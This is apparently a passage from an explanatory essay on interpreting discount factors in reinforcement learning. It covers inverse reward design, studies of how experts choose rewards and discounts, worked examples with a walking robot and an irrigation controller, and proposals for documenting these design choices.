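|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much data | Same γ | Higher γ | Same γ, unless batches grow too | Same γ |
| Lower risk of stopping | Higher γ | Same γ | Same γ | Same γ |
| Better credit assignment | Same γ | Same γ | Higher γ | Same γ |
| Time step half as long | Higher γ | Probably higher γ | Probably higher γ | Same γ |

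People may not know what they would do in a situation they haven't faced, so the history of a project that went through one of these changes is better evidence.

### Inferring intentions from a written reward

A reader who assumes that designers choose well can still allow for mistakes by estimating how likely they are, as inverse reward design does for reward functions.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She writes a reward function for training grounds that contain only grass and dirt. Later the robot comes across lava, which she never thought to penalise. If it optimises her reward function exactly as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

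Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, rather than as a definition of it. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the training setting:

P(written reward | true reward, training setting) ∝ exp(β × U)

U is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, and at a very high β the designer almost always picks one of the best options. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

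Since there was no lava in training, a reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour there as the reward Alice wrote. The method therefore treats the two rewards as equally likely to be what she meant, and a cautious robot goes around the lava. In simulated grids, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that maximised the written reward. The drawback is that a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

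#### Extending the method to discounts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the planning horizon as given and infer only the reward. The following extension, which is not in their paper, covers a designer who chooses a reward and a discount together:

P(written reward, γ | true reward, γ_eval, setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

Training with the written reward and a discount γ produces a policy, and V is that policy's value under the true reward and the evaluation discount, γ_eval. The setting now includes the amount of data and the learning algorithm, since both affect the trained policy. With little data, the γ that gives the highest V may be well below γ_eval.

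*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be among the rewards the designer can choose from. Similarly, the true discount is not among the options when a designer who cares about undiscounted reward has to train with a γ below 1.

To apply the extension to the bus task, suppose the written rewards are the true ones, the planner has an exact model, and the bus starts with a low-mileage engine. The designer can choose a γ of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. At 0.5 the planner runs worn engines forever, and at either of the higher values it replaces them. With β = 1, the chance of each choice is as follows.

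| Evaluation discount | Chooses 0.5 | Chooses 0.9 | Chooses 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

If both kinds of designer are equally common, seeing γ = 0.5 makes it 83 percent likely that the evaluation discount is 0.5, while seeing γ = 0.99 makes it only 59 percent likely that the evaluation discount is 0.9. A γ of 0.9 is exactly as informative as 0.99, because both lead to the same policy.

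The higher discount factors are weak evidence about a designer's assumptions, even though no designer in this model copies a default. A designer who evaluates at 0.5 has little reason to avoid them, because for that designer, replacing worn engines lowers the bus's value only from 1.47 to 1.40.

The method assumes that designers' mistakes are random and independent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as a limitation. Random mistakes only weaken the evidence, but if most designers make the same mistake, a reader who doesn't know about it will keep drawing the same wrong conclusion.

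### How well experts choose

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how rewards interact with discounts and how experts design rewards. They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

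The experimenters trained agents with 5,196 reward functions at three discounts, using Q-learning, a basic method that learns the value of each action in each state. Ten agents trained for 2,000 episodes with each combination of reward function and discount. The experimenters ranked the reward functions at each discount by the total score the agents earned during training, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

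| Discounts compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |

A τ of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, a reward function that outperforms another at γ = 0.99 also outperforms it at γ = 0.8 only about 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents at each of two discounts, using one reward function that gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. At 0.99, the agents were fed on an average of between 2 and 10 of the 200 steps in an episode. At 0.8, the average was between 43 and 51. A possible explanation is that learning takes much longer at 0.99 because a constant reward of −1 pulls value estimates towards −100, compared with only −5 at 0.8.

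The best reward function changed too. At γ = 0.99, it gave the agent 0.5 for being fed and −0.05 for being hungry, whether or not the agent was thirsty. At γ = 0.5, it gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being hungry.

The scores cover all of training, so they measure how fast the agents learned as well as what they learned. The rankings might agree better after longer training. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since many of the reward functions may have been about equally bad.

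#### Thirty experts and one small grid

In the second part of the research, 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each person's reward function and discount and compared it with the intended behaviour. For 53 percent of the experts, the two differed in at least one layout of the grid.

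One expert gave a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. When the food is far from the water, the best policy for these rewards is to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty.

The experts thought aloud as they worked. Eighty-three percent treated rewards as ratings of how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Nearly all added rewards for intermediate steps such as drinking, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone.

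These results seriously weaken the assumption that designers choose well. A discount factor matters only because rewards accumulate, and most of the experts didn't seem to be thinking about accumulation. Many of them also made the same mistake, so the random errors that inverse reward design assumes don't describe it.

But the study includes little detail on how the experts picked γ, and a real project takes longer than an hour, so a team can test many discounts and find a good one without understanding why it works. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. If they chose their discounts the same way, a reader can assume that each γ worked acceptably with its reward function and algorithm, but not that it reflects a considered view of the task.

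The level of skill also depends on how people are asked. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without AI expertise could write reward functions that reproduce a behaviour shown in a video. In the main study, 53 percent of the reward functions were wrong. In two variants, one with clearer videos and one with a simpler way of entering rewards, the figure was 33 percent. The samples were small and the participants didn't choose a discount, but the difference suggests that a reader can't estimate β in one project and apply it to another.

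### Reading the reward and the discount together

Booth and colleagues tested each expert's reward function at that expert's own discount, so the 53 percent failure rate applies to pairs of a reward function and a discount. The same reward function can pass at one discount and fail at another. For example, the original bus rewards lead to replacing worn engines at γ = 0.7 but not at γ = 0.5.

The low correlations don't prove that the best discount depends on the reward function, since one discount could have been better for every reward function. Nguyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they subtracted a constant from every reward, their best discount fell from 1 to 0.99 at all four problem sizes. When they instead divided the original rewards by the problem size, γ = 1 still did better than 0.99. A reader who saw only the two best discounts might think that two teams disagreed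 about the length of the task, but the same team tested both discounts on the same task.

#### How much foresight a reward function needs

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) measure how far ahead an agent must look to behave as intended. Their measure, the subjective discount of a reward function, is the lowest discount for which the intended policy is optimal at every discount from there up to the task's. For the original bus rewards and a task discount of 0.9, the subjective discount is about 0.61.

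They calculated it for a chain of 60 states in which the agent should walk from one end to the other. The task's own discount was 0.95.

| Rewards | Subjective discount | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for every step | 0.925 | 13 |
| Rewards at every third state, rising towards the goal | 0.823 | 6 |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.213 | 1.3 |

At γ = 0.95, the best policy is the same in all three cases. With the last set of rewards, almost any discount would give that policy, so a designer's choice of 0.95 is not evidence that the agent needs to look 20 steps ahead. In the experiments, agents generally learned faster from reward functions with lower subjective discounts, which gives designers a reason to prefer them.

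Reward shaping often makes a short horizon workable. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) names shaping and the training discount as the two main ways to modify an agent's objective to help it learn. In driving research, Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for passing other cars. With such rewards, a program can learn to make progress with a horizon of a few seconds, even if the journey takes half an hour. The short horizon then reflects the designer's confidence in the shaping. That confidence may be misplaced. For example, a penalty for changing lanes can keep a car too close to a pedestrian.

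The termination rule is also evidence of the designer's assumptions, because ending an episode is mathematically the same as applying a discount of zero after its last step. In Pitis's framework, the discount can depend on the state and the action, so a single function can describe both γ and the end of the task.

### The same 0.99 in two projects

The remaining assumption is that the reader knows the surrounding facts. Outsiders rarely know all of them, but even a few can rule out some possible reasons for the discount. For example, two hypothetical projects might both report γ = 0.99.

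| | Walking robot | Irrigation controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.02 seconds | 1 day |
| Effective horizon | 2 seconds | 100 days |
| Data | 500 million simulated steps | Records of 20 seasons |
| λ (advantage estimation) | 0.95 | 1 |
| Reward | Forward speed at every step | Value of the harvest minus daily water costs |
| End of episode | A fall, or 20 seconds | Harvest on day 120 |

If the robot's discount stood for a risk of stopping, the robot would have to break down after two seconds on average, which makes no sense if it usually walks for the full 20 seconds. Scarce data is also an unlikely reason, given 500 million steps. The remaining explanations are that the designer wanted to reduce noise from long returns or copied a default. The λ of 0.95 fits the noise explanation, because it limits the direct influence of later prediction errors to about 17 steps, or a third of a second.

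Because a fall ends the episode, γ also determines how much future reward the robot loses by falling. Suppose it earns about 1 per step while walking. A fall then loses it up to 100 in discounted future reward at γ = 0.99, but at most 10 at γ = 0.9. A lower γ could therefore make the robot walk more recklessly. If the designers replaced the reward for speed with an energy penalty of 1 per step, the best policy would be to fall immediately, since that would end the penalties.

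For the irrigation controller, a 1 percent daily risk would mean that only 30 percent of crops survive until harvest. A farm that loses one crop in ten would need a γ of about 0.9991. Impatience doesn't explain the discount either, because money would have to grow 39-fold in a year to justify it. Noise doesn't explain it if most of the noise comes from the harvest, because discounting shrinks the harvest's noise and signal by the same factor. The likely reasons are the small number of seasons and, again, a copied default.

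The choice may lead the controller to give seedlings too little water, a side effect the designers may not have intended. On the first day, the harvest counts for only 30 percent of its full value, so a litre of water must add more than three times its cost to that value to seem worthwhile.

Without the water costs, γ would not affect which policy is best, because every policy's reward would come on day 120 and be discounted by the same amount. γ would matter again if the controller could also decide when to harvest, because a crop that ripened ten days earlier would count for about 11 percent more.

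Even the length of a step can be hard to determine. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, a step is a distance along a nerve fibre. Programs trained on scans with 2-millimetre voxels (three-dimensional pixels) did very badly on scans with 1-millimetre voxels until the experimenters halved the step from 0.75 to 0.375 millimetres. At γ = 0.85, the smaller step shortens the effective horizon from 5 to 2.5 millimetres, but the horizon is still 2.5 voxels long.

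On one dataset, the steps were also only a third as long as in the earlier study that had favoured high discount factors. The programs would have needed a higher γ to cover the same distance along a fibre, yet the search mostly selected lower values. The gap between the two studies' horizons is therefore even larger in millimetres than in steps.

### What designers could write down

In either invented project, the team may have copied a default discount factor, and no fact about the robot or the farm can rule that out. A reader would need a record of how the team arrived at the number.

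*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers update throughout a system's life. In it, they state the planning horizon, which effects of the system the optimisation takes into account, and which modelling choices result from limited computing power, statistics or measurement. They also explain how better computers and more data might change those choices, which would distinguish a γ lowered for lack of data from one that describes the task. A changelog records each update and its reason, which would suit a system like OpenAI Five, whose discount changed several times.

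But none of the questions includes the discount factor. A designer could answer the question about the horizon with "about ten seconds" without giving γ, the time step or the measure of horizon used.

The 2022 paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* lists the horizon as one of four design choices that can create risks for society. In its driving example, a short horizon covers reactions to signs and obstacles, and a longer one covers merging and passing. If designers list the manoeuvres a system should plan, readers can check whether its horizon in seconds is long enough for each one.

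*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* observes that lowering γ for stability has made it unclear whether γ is part of the task or a setting of the algorithm. Recording the task's discount separately from the one used in training would restore the distinction. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define the reward function twice, once for the true task and once for training. Designers can already do the same with the discount. A complete record would therefore contain two reward functions and two discounts, along with the time step, λ, the amount of data and the termination rule.

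Some recent papers already document part of this. Nguyen and colleagues ran three policies 1,000 times each and compared the episode lengths with the 100-step horizon of the default γ, 0.99. They then tested five discounts with three reward functions. Readers can see why they questioned the default and which reward functions it suits.

Samiei and colleagues spaced their ten discounts so that each roughly doubles the effective horizon of the one before. The best discount was 0.969, with a horizon of 32 steps. Its neighbours had horizons of 16 and 64, so the true optimum could lie anywhere between 16 and 64 steps.

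For the irrigation controller, a useful entry could be short. It might state that the team evaluates the controller on undiscounted profit per season and trains it at γ = 0.99 per day. It might add that the team compared 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 on seasons left out of training, found that 0.9 did worse and the others did about equally well, and kept 0.99 because an earlier version had used it. A reader would then know that the team rejected 0.9 because of the test results and chose 0.99 from the rest out of habit.
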